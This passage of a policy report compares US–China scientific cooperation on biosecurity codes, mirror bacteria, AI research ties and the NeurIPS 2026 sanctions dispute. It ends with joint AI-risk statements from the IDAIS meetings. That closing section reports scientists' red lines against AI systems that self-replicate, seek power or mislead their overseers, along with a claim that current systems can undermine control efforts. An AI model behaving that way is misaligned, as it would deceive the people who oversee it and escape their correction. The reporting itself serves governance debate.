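The partners kept most of the subjects in the Chinese draft and rewrote nearly all of its demands.

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2021 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Scientists "shall" follow the code | Scientists, institutions and governments "are encouraged" to use elements of it |
| Biological weapons | Only the preamble mentions them | Scientists should know the laws against them and recognize that biology can help to develop them |
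| Dangerous findings | Restrain or stop the spread of findings that non-state actors might abuse or that threaten public health | Balance the benefits of publishing against the harm |
| Review | Each institution sets up an independent committee and vets publications | Each institution sets up "appropriate mechanisms and processes" |
| Misconduct | Academics publicly denounce it | Scientists strive to prevent it |
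| Training | No separate point | Regular ethical training, with a principle of its own |

Some of these changes made the code more relevant to rival states. The nine points in the 2016 draft included no rule against working on biological weapons, and the point on publication singled out misuse by non-state actors, which usually means terrorists. The draft therefore contained no clear objection to working for a government weapons programme. The 2021 text says that scientists have a special responsibility to use biology for peaceful purposes, and that they should know and observe international law as well as their own country's.

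Other changes weakened the code. The 2021 text has no penalties, whereas the 2016 draft included public condemnation by colleagues, though only for academic misconduct. The 2021 text also drops the independent review committees and replaces explicit protection of research subjects' privacy and informed consent with a general duty to protect their welfare.

The organizers have described the meetings but not who asked for which change, though some changes are easy to explain. The unofficial English translation of the 2016 draft calls for a better "censorship mechanism on publication", which an American university could hardly have endorsed. The Chinese term is milder, usually meaning review or vetting. The draft also opposed "news speculation" about biological incidents and used "Community of Shared Future for Mankind", a favourite phrase of the Chinese leadership. The final guidelines omit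 all these passages. The partners probably softened the rest because they wanted many countries to accept the text, and institutions can adapt general principles to their own laws more easily than firm rules.

### The ten principles and a difficult experiment

The Johns Hopkins center sorts the principles into scientists' general responsibilities, their responsibilities in the course of research, and the responsibilities of institutions. Under the first three principles, which are the most general, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know and obey the relevant laws, and act with integrity while remembering that others could misuse their work. The next five cover a project from laboratory work to public communication. Scientists should protect research participants, manage risks, train staff, publish with care and explain their work honestly. Under the ninth, universities,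 funders and regulators should guard against misuse, and the tenth encourages international cooperation. A footnote defines "scientists" to include people who fund, plan, teach or oversee biology, in companies as well as public bodies.

Suppose a university team wants to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The results could help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain early, but they could also help someone make one.

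The fifth principle, on managing research, applies before the team starts. Scientists should identify the risks and consider possible misuse at every stage, and their institution should have rules and some form of oversight. The team would be at fault if it first thought about misuse when a journal editor asked, as would the university if it had no procedure for reviewing such work.

The principle does not settle whether the experiment should go ahead. The guidelines do not list forbidden experiments, set a maximum acceptable risk or specify who makes the final decision. A committee of colleagues from the team's own department could approve the work, even if the committee had a strong interest in the grant.

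If the experiment succeeds, the team and the journal should, under the seventh principle, strike a balance between the benefits of publication and the potential harm. They could publish everything, withhold the list of mutations, share it only with laboratories that monitor influenza, or publish nothing. A virologist worried mainly about natural pandemics and a security expert worried mainly about terrorists could reach opposite conclusions and both say they had struck a balance. The 2016 draft would have pushed the team toward withholding the results. But much of microbiology "might be abused" by somebody, so a laboratory that applied the draft's rule literally would also withhold many useful papers.

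The code has to leave some room for judgement, because the value and danger of an experiment depend on details that no short code can foresee. But between rivals this is a serious weakness. If a laboratory in Baltimore published the mutations while one in Tianjin kept them secret, or the other way round, neither could show that the other had broken the code, and nobody has the job of checking.

The principles on law and training might still do some good. Many scientists in the Soviet programme said that nobody had told them about the BWC, and a biologist who knows what the treaty bans is at least harder to deceive. But better training would have made little difference to Yuri Ovchinnikov, who proposed the weapons himself.

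### Wide endorsement, little sign of adoption

The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines in July 2021. One of its committees had reviewed the text, and its steering committee had approved it on behalf of the member academies, which include the US National Academy of Sciences. The endorsement therefore carries some prestige, but it does not show that 140 academies each debated the text or promised to apply it.

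The organizers then had the guidelines translated into the six official UN languages and presented them at scientific and diplomatic meetings, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members. In their accounts from 2021 and 2022, the organizers do not name a university, journal or funder that changed its rules as a result, but that was early, and codes often spread slowly. There is still little public evidence that the guidelines have changed what any laboratory does, and even less that they have stopped an experiment.

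Supporters hoped to repeat the success of the Hague guidelines. In an appeal published before the 2022 review conference, the InterAcademy Partnership pointed out that chemists' professional associations had adopted those guidelines and used them in training. It partly credited the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had commissioned them, and wanted similar backing from BWC members. But the chemical weapons organization has inspectors and a permanent staff, whereas the BWC has only a small support unit. The members themselves would have to endorse the biological guidelines, and they act by consensus, so a single government can block a text that its own scientists support.

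### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

China presented the guidelines to other governments soon after they were finished. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, introduced them at a BWC meeting on 2 September 2021. Three weeks later, Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* asked the UN to circulate the text to the General Assembly. The letter acknowledged the American contribution by crediting Johns Hopkins alongside Tianjin University.

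The US government welcomed the guidelines but did not endorse China's campaign for them. *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the State Department called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" and hoped scientific institutions would use the guidelines, but did not comment on China's introduction of them in Geneva. In April the department had accused China of activities that raised concerns about its compliance with the BWC, citing military medical institutions that worked on toxins. The details were classified. Officials who suspected a Chinese violation had a reason not to help China present itself as the leader on biosecurity.

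In April 2022 China and Pakistan, with Brazil as a co-sponsor, asked the coming review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to "endorse" the guidelines and to have later meetings report on their use (*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*, 2022). The conference met from 28 November to 16 December and could not agree on a final declaration. Its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) contains a separate set of decisions, which do not mention the guidelines. The omission was not necessarily a rejection, because governments disagreed about much else.

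The conference did set up a working group to find, also by consensus, ways of strengthening the treaty. Its chairman included the guidelines in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), issued that October. Under this draft, governments would "welcome" the guidelines as one of several useful models for voluntary use. This was already less than the endorsement China had wanted, and by the following August the wording had changed from "welcome" to "acknowledge".

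On 17 August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) records that Iran wanted governments only to "take note" of the guidelines, which in diplomatic language implies no approval. Russia indicated that it disagreed with the United States. China said an earlier text had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Diplomats were by now arguing over how weak the verb had to be for all of them to accept it, although even endorsement would not make the guidelines binding.

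CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the remaining days of the meeting and records no agreement on the sentence. By the end, delegates had provisionally agreed on more than 90 per cent of the draft report, but they could abandon these agreements if the report as a whole failed. The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December and was due to finish on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world would never recover, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The guidelines' place in the final report depends on the December session and the 2027 review conference.

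China has found more support in South-East Asia. Participants at a regional workshop on the BWC endorsed the guidelines as a practical model. This was apparently the meeting that China and Malaysia organized in Guangzhou, where UNODA counted more than 70 people from ten South-East Asian countries, along with representatives of 15 Chinese institutions. Because China was a host, the endorsement is weaker evidence of independent demand than one from a meeting elsewhere would have been.

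### A shared code or a Chinese one

Many people outside the drafting group have seen the guidelines as a Chinese project. The first draft was Chinese, the guidelines are named after a Chinese city, and Chinese diplomats have done most of the promotion. In 2021, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post described them as a Chinese initiative that came out of an effort led by China and Pakistan, at a time when China was seeking a larger role in biosecurity. Tianjin's scholars also worked closely with their foreign ministry, as Chinese scientists in international security talks generally have to.

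This probably made the guidelines harder for Washington to accept. If governments endorsed them, China could claim a diplomatic success, while the United States would gain only a text its institutions could already use. China also introduced them in Geneva about a week after American intelligence agencies published a summary of their findings on the origins of Covid-19. The BWC meeting was an ordinary reason for the timing, but suspicious officials could easily see it as an attempt to draw attention away from the findings.

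Still, Chinese authorship cannot fully explain the objections to the Tianjin sentence in August 2026. The State Department knew where the draft came from when it supported the work in 2021. At the August meeting, American delegates also raised questions about legally binding verification and objected to letting donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for international cooperation. CBW Events suggested that the objection to outside donors might reflect a change in American policy. The proposal to delete the Tianjin sentence may have been part of the same change. Iran, which had no reason to help Washington against Beijing, also wanted weaker wording.

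The scientists might have avoided some of the trouble by asking several governments, including the American one, to present the guidelines together. An academy network could also have promoted them without seeking government endorsement. But the guidelines might never have reached the BWC's agenda without Chinese diplomats, since no other government had pressed for a code for years. Experts from both countries agreed on the guidelines, but only China's government was willing to put political effort into them, and the American government came to oppose even mentioning them.

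### The call not to make mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a much more specific appeal, about mirror bacteria, in the journal *Science*. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize such an organism, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least another decade.

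They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to pay for work aimed at creating them. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs.

The Chinese scientists who joined the appeal included Chenli Liu in Shenzhen, Xinguang Zhu in Shanghai, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, one of the scholars behind the Tianjin guidelines. Thomas Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center, also signed, so the two institutions that had agreed on general principles in 2021 were now both represented in a specific call not to build mirror cells. Other signatories included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working toward a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

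Like the Tianjin guidelines, the appeal has no penalties or inspectors. But a funder can apply it without weighing benefits against harms case by case, and a scientist who announced a mirror bacterium would clearly have ignored it. The signatories acted in their own names and did not need governments to agree on wording. Adamala also stopped work because of the danger, and evidence of that kind is missing for the Tianjin guidelines.

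Mirror life was an easier case in other ways. Very few laboratories were trying to make a mirror cell, and those that stopped gave up a distant goal. An army would have little use for an organism that might kill its own country's people and crops, so rivals had less reason to suspect each other of pursuing it in secret. Many countries already do research on dangerous viruses, which has military, medical and commercial value, so people who signed a similar appeal about that work would have to give up far more.

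Agreement may also become harder as the science advances. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA, did not sign the appeal. It permits research on such molecules, but a mirror cell would need many of the same parts. Biologists in both countries will have to decide at what point useful chemistry becomes the construction of an organism, and a strict limit would most hurt the laboratories whose work is closest to it.

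## How closely American and Chinese AI researchers are connected

American and Chinese AI researchers have written tens of thousands of papers together and submit their work to the same conferences. Some founders of Chinese AI companies earned their doctorates in the United States.

American and Chinese AI researchers are therefore much better connected than the physicists who first met at Pugwash in 1957, but some of the connections are weakening. The connections also differ in how much contact they involve. Co-authors may talk every week for months, while a researcher can cite a paper without ever speaking to the person who wrote it. Two people who attended the same university may be lifelong friends or have no relationship at all.

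### Joint papers

The simplest measure is the number of papers with authors in both countries. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) cites Georgetown University data showing more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than for any other pair of countries. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that Digital Science, a research technology company, examined publications up to 2024 and found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of each of the United States, Britain and the European Union.

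These totals can grow just because both countries publish more. Take two invented years:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an American author | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Papers with a Chinese author | 250 | 2,500 |
| Joint papers | 50 | 120 |
| Average output of the two countries | 500 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of that average | 10% | 6% |

The average here is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two countries' totals, which keeps the larger country from dominating the result. Joint papers more than doubled, but the two countries' output grew faster, so relative closeness fell. Joint work fell from a fifth of Chinese papers to about a twentieth but rose from 5 to 7.5 per cent of American papers, so researchers in the two countries could accurately disagree about whether contact had increased.

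*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, uses a refined version of this calculation. It covers more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies and gives a joint paper less weight if it also has authors from other countries. American-Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019, and its intensity has since fallen back toward its 2005 level. The United States is still China's largest research partner, but the share of China's international collaborations that include American scientists has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to little more than a quarter now.

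For AI alone, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the real number of joint papers with the number that chance would produce. They took nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and assigned them to countries by the authors' institutions. For each year they generated 500 random versions of the world's collaboration network. In these versions each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers, but the links were otherwise random. They then calculated a score for each pair of countries:

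z = (real number of joint papers − average number in the random versions) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the random versions differ from one another. Gallo and colleagues treat a score above 2 as a sign of an unusually close tie. The adjustment matters because countries differ in size. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but France accounted for almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's joint papers and about 5 per cent of Italy's.

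The United States and China have produced more joint AI papers since 2008 than any other pair of countries, and the number rose steadily. It is still lower than expected, and the shortfall has widened since the 2000s because the expected number rose faster. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually close ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other.

Gallo and colleagues describe this as polarization into two spheres of influence, but their own results suggest some caution. By the same measure, Britain, Germany, France and Italy, the largest AI producers in Europe, have also been moving apart from one another, though they are not hostile to each other. Large research countries may need each other less as they grow. The gap between the United States and China also began to widen many years before the American restrictions of 2018, so the restrictions cannot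 be its only cause.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science to extend the record to 2025, and they divide the period into four phases. Western countries led a network with a single centre from 2000 to 2009, and China emerged as a second centre from 2010 to 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain, and the network has been splitting since 2022. China publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the structure of the network. Marina Zhang, the first author, said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that the American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has since declined.

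The studies disagree about the raw count, which was still rising in 2021 in Gallo's data. Some disagreement is to be expected because they use different databases and definitions of AI. In the narrower field of advanced neural network applications, the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* found that joint papers fell by 54 per cent over a decade, while joint work on seismic imaging grew by 42 per cent. Scientists in the two countries therefore still work together, but they have pulled back most in fields with military or commercial value, where a shared view of danger would be most useful.

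The Quincy Institute wants the United States to keep working with China, while ASPI wants democracies to build research networks with partners they trust. Both report a decline, and the finding is more believable because their aims differ so much.

All these figures assign authors to countries by where they work. If a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes a paper with a former teacher in Beijing, it counts as a collaboration between the US and China, but a paper by two Chinese-born engineers at Google counts as entirely American. The databases also omit research that companies choose not to publish, which may include their most dangerous results.

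### Citations, conferences and shared models

Researchers in the two countries also cite each other less than Gallo and colleagues would expect from the countries' research output. This gap has widened too, although the number of citations keeps rising. Citations are good evidence that methods travel but poor evidence of a relationship. A leading Soviet biologist, for example, first learned of genetic engineering from an article in *Nature*. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese AI researchers continue to cite and build on American work even though they write fewer papers with Americans.

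Ideas now move in both directions. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the neural network architecture behind current models, and that innovations from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have changed how the industry works. American start-ups also build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An engineer in San Francisco may use a Chinese model every day without knowing anyone who made it, and neither kind of count would include that connection.

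AI researchers meet at conferences, and one of the most important is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). About 25,000 people attended in 2025, KrASIA reports, and the organizers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed more authors than any other institution, with Google second. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined all the accepted papers and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main centres.

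The two groups may mix little even where many Chinese researchers are present. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who helped organize the 2025 conference, said he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. The publication figures show that collaboration is more common than this across AI as a whole. His description may still be accurate for the people he knows, and researchers probably decide whom to approach by what they see around them.

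### Where researchers trained and where they work

Migration has created ties that co-authorship figures don't capture. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

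This figure is remarkably high after six years of visa trouble and suspicion. But these researchers already had careers in the United States by 2019, so the study cannot show what a talented student in Beijing would choose today. Other evidence suggests that more such students now stay in China. In the 2019 sample, 56 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were in the United States and 37 per cent were in China. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of all sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

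China's share of the people entering the field has also grown. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, compared with 29 per cent in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang report that people of Chinese origin already made up nearly half of the authors in 2022. If the samples are comparable, most of the change happened between 2019 and 2022.

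DeepSeek, whose model rivalled American systems in January 2025, is the best-studied Chinese laboratory. In an update published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. These 80 are also the most cited researchers in the group. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates when it says that a team educated entirely in China built the model.

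The true proportion who trained only in China may be higher, because Johnston and Zegart found no affiliations for 85 authors, some of whom may be recent graduates of Chinese universities with few earlier publications. Even so, while ten of the 31 core team members named on all seven papers had never been affiliated with a foreign institution, up to 21 may have been.

Most of the Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed in the United States, while most of the American-trained researchers in Johnston and Zegart's study went home. The studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang chose researchers who were working in the United States, and Johnston and Zegart chose researchers who had written a Chinese company's papers, so few of those who had stayed in America could appear in their sample. Neither study gives a return rate for all Chinese AI researchers.

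The returnees may matter out of proportion to their number. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote papers there with some of the field's most influential researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that some American start-ups now use. American AI researchers can read the names of DeepSeek's staff on its papers, and some can probably call a former classmate there, whereas Western biologists in the 1970s did not know who worked for Biopreparat.

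### What keeps researchers apart

The American government began tightening the rules for Chinese students and researchers in 2018. Applicants waited so long for visa renewals that some did not know whether they could finish their degrees, and officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Several engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues. Fewer flights have also made travel harder. At the end of 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still below 30 per cent of its pre-pandemic level.

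The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, frightened people more. It was meant to catch economic spies, but many of its cases were against academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

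The best measurement of the damage comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health investigated scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties, and Jia, Roberts and two colleagues studied the effects in 2024. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* reports that scientists in the United States who had collaborators in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries. The comparison is sensible because both groups worked with foreigners, but only one had reason to fear an investigation. AI researchers depend less on hospitals and biological samples, so the effect on them could be smaller.

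The same article reports that the number of researchers listing both an American and a Chinese affiliation fell by more than 20 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Some researchers had probably given up one affiliation, but others may have kept both but stopped listing one. If so, publication records exaggerate the loss of contact, and the remaining contact is harder for others to see.

American rules became stricter in 2026. In a letter dated 8 July, the National Science Foundation said it would forbid the researchers it funds to work with organizations on the government's restricted lists, many of them Chinese. The ban is to take effect during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October (Hsiao 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The foundation previously decided case by case, and the new ban also covers the listed organizations' employees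 (Quaggin 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). On 19 October the Pentagon announced that a group of American universities had dealt with all the ties it had identified between them and institutions on the Pentagon's own list. China's commerce ministry called such measures discriminatory and promised to protect Chinese institutions (People's Daily Online 2026, *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*).

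The restrictions may prevent transfers of military technology, but they also limit which Chinese researchers Americans can meet. Laboratories that work for the Chinese armed forces are more likely to be on a list, so Americans lose touch first with the people whose restraint would matter most. The Soviet Union imposed a similar separation by keeping its own weapons biologists away from foreigners, whereas here the American government imposes part of the separation.

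Chinese policy discourages contact too. In July 2023 a revised counter-espionage law broadened the definition of spying, which makes it risky to discuss unpublished work with a foreigner. The Quincy Institute says many Chinese researchers now think relying on American partners could harm their careers, and some research groups avoid them by choice. American researchers are cautious as well. Ren said colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that the school now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

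### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

On 23 March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. It barred institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government search tool that covers many more organizations than the law required the conference to exclude. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the rule would have applied to reviewing and editing papers as well as submitting them. The affected institutions included Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

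The reaction was quick. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who was not personally affected, refused to review papers. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), China's largest federation of technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding from Chinese scientists who had applied for help to attend.

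The organizers reversed the rule on 27 March. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and apologized for the alarm they had caused (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected policy excludes only organizations on a narrower sanctions list, as in earlier years. But CAST still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers, because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

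The international scientific unions had dealt with unwelcoming governments by moving their congresses. Here, holding the meeting abroad does not avoid American sanctions law. The main meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, but the foundation that runs it is in California, so the law applies wherever the researchers meet. Some critics proposed moving the foundation itself out of the United States.

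Governments can sometimes be persuaded to loosen such rules. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. This let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers continue reviewing Iranian papers.

The boycott does not seem to have reached every conference. Mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44 per cent of the top 50 institutions' contribution to the International Conference on Learning Representations in Rio de Janeiro that April, according to an analysis in the South China Morning Post. But researchers must have submitted most of those papers before the dispute, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would do afterwards. CAST has also asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how they could compete better with foreign ones. If the Chinese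 conferences become competitive enough, young Chinese researchers could have successful careers without meeting many Americans.

### Europe, Singapore and other countries

Researchers in other countries might keep American and Chinese researchers in touch. Gallo and colleagues traced how closely the 30 countries that publish the most AI research worked with the United States and China between 2000 and 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A large group, including Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved closer to China. Five countries in that group, India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, also moved away from the United States.

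Taiwan's presence shows that these groups reflect research habits rather than political loyalty. They also reflect changes in how closely countries worked together rather than the level of collaboration, so India counts as moving away from the United States even though it still worked with it unusually often. Some placements depend on the method used. Australia moved toward China alone in the main analysis, but toward both countries when Gallo and colleagues corrected for a statistical weakness.

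Policy has changed in several of these countries since the data were collected. Australia's main research funding council gave A$90 million to projects with collaborators in China in 2019 and A$33 million in 2024. Britain's national funding agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Yet ASPI found that Britain's research ties with China have levelled off since 2021 rather than clearly fallen, which suggests that researchers found other money or were finishing earlier projects. Italy has instead increased its research ties with China, partly because its universities were short of funds after the debt crisis of 2009 and China's were not.

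Singapore seems a natural place for American and Chinese researchers to meet. Two of its universities, Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore, stood out at NeurIPS in 2025 among institutions outside the United States and China, as did universities in Abu Dhabi and South Korea. Judging by its publications, however, Singapore is among the countries moving toward China and away from the United States. It could still be a good host, since arranging a good meeting does not require equal numbers of co-authors in the two countries.

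Zhang and colleagues want governments to strengthen "bridge" nations, and Gallo and colleagues think the European Union is well placed to be one. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that scholars have paid too little attention to middle powers, which she calls technological swing states.

A country can work closely with both sides without connecting them. One laboratory in Paris may write papers with researchers in Beijing while another writes papers with researchers at Stanford, without the Americans and Chinese ever meeting. Sweden connected rival scientists in the 1960s by paying for SIPRI's joint projects on biological weapons. France or Singapore would probably have to do something similar to connect American and Chinese researchers, and the number of papers they publish with each side is weak evidence of whether they are willing to.

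### Methods, friendships and norms

American and Chinese AI researchers are connected closely enough for a technique to spread between them within weeks. Through these connections, many people have also come to know both countries well and could explain one side's worries to the other. None of the figures on papers, degrees or jobs shows that these people would agree on which AI research is too dangerous, and Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted biological weapons despite his Western contacts.

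AI researchers may have learned a different norm from one another, which is to share their work. Under its mission statement, NeurIPS exists to foster "the exchange of research advances". Successful students in the field learn to publish quickly and let others build on their results. When Yang's company gives away a powerful model, it is doing something much of the field has long admired. A norm of restraint would sometimes require the company to keep such a model private.

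Chinese students also cannot learn a consensus on the dangers of AI from their American training, because American researchers do not have one. Researchers in the same department may disagree sharply, so a Chinese doctoral student could go home with either side's view or with no interest in the question.

Comparing researchers within China would be one way to test the inference. If study abroad spreads a norm of restraint, researchers who trained in the United States should be more worried about dangerous AI than equally senior colleagues who trained only in China, and the laboratories they lead should show more restraint. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that people who choose to study abroad had different views before they left. If the two groups were alike, their views on restraint probably came from something other than American universities, such as their employers,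 their government or what they had seen the models do.

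## Joint statements on AI risk by Chinese and Western scientists

Between 2023 and 2026, a small group of AI scientists from China, North America and Europe held five meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At each one they signed a statement on the dangers of advanced AI and what governments should do about them. Supporters present the meetings as a successor to Pugwash. The statements are the best public evidence that leading researchers in China and the West fear some of the same things. They are weaker evidence of a common policy, because the scientists' demands changed from one meeting to the next.

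### From Oxford to London

The scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. They published their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

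The group believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. It wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. It also wanted governments to define red lines and to ensure that any system that crossed one was shut down at once, along with all its copies. It said AI companies should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Chinese version of the statement is slightly stricter, saying that developers "must" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines and must obtain approval, where the English says they "should" satisfy regulators.

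In Beijing in March 2024, two dozen people signed a list of red lines. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had spent a decade at Google. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
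- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The scientists also proposed an international audit of each country's AI rules. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who according to IDAIS "expressed enthusiasm".

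The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The scientists tried to work out how to verify that developers had kept to the red lines. They proposed early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument good enough to convince other scientists that the system was safe. Independent auditors would check it.

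States would also need to check one another. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for research into methods that would let a government confirm a developer's test results and, later, another government's declarations about large training runs. The methods might include outside audits, software records of what a system had done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Nobody yet had a system ready to use. Two versions of the text are in circulation, which may mean the signatories disagreed about how much to spend on the research. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets an eventual target of a third of AI research spending, and the other asks only for "a significant fraction".

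The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future problem, but the signatories said that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for rigorous safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate that verification, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organization whose head signed the statement, describes a heightened sense of urgency but notes that much of the content repeated earlier texts.

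The latest meeting was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host with the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the series. The scientists predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very little capacity of their own would have access to some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and they thought biological misuse would follow soon after.

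They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. A "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" would set out these rules. They also wanted only verified users to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. Because open-weight models can't be recalled after release, they wanted the companies that release them to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They wanted governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

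### Whether the demands grew firmer

| Meeting | Main danger | What should not happen | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | A system that crosses a red line, not yet defined, keeps running | National regulators and outside auditors |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Any system crosses one of five red lines | National regulators, themselves subject to international audit |
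| Venice, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | A developer deploys a highly capable model without a convincing safety case | Independent auditors and, eventually, other states |
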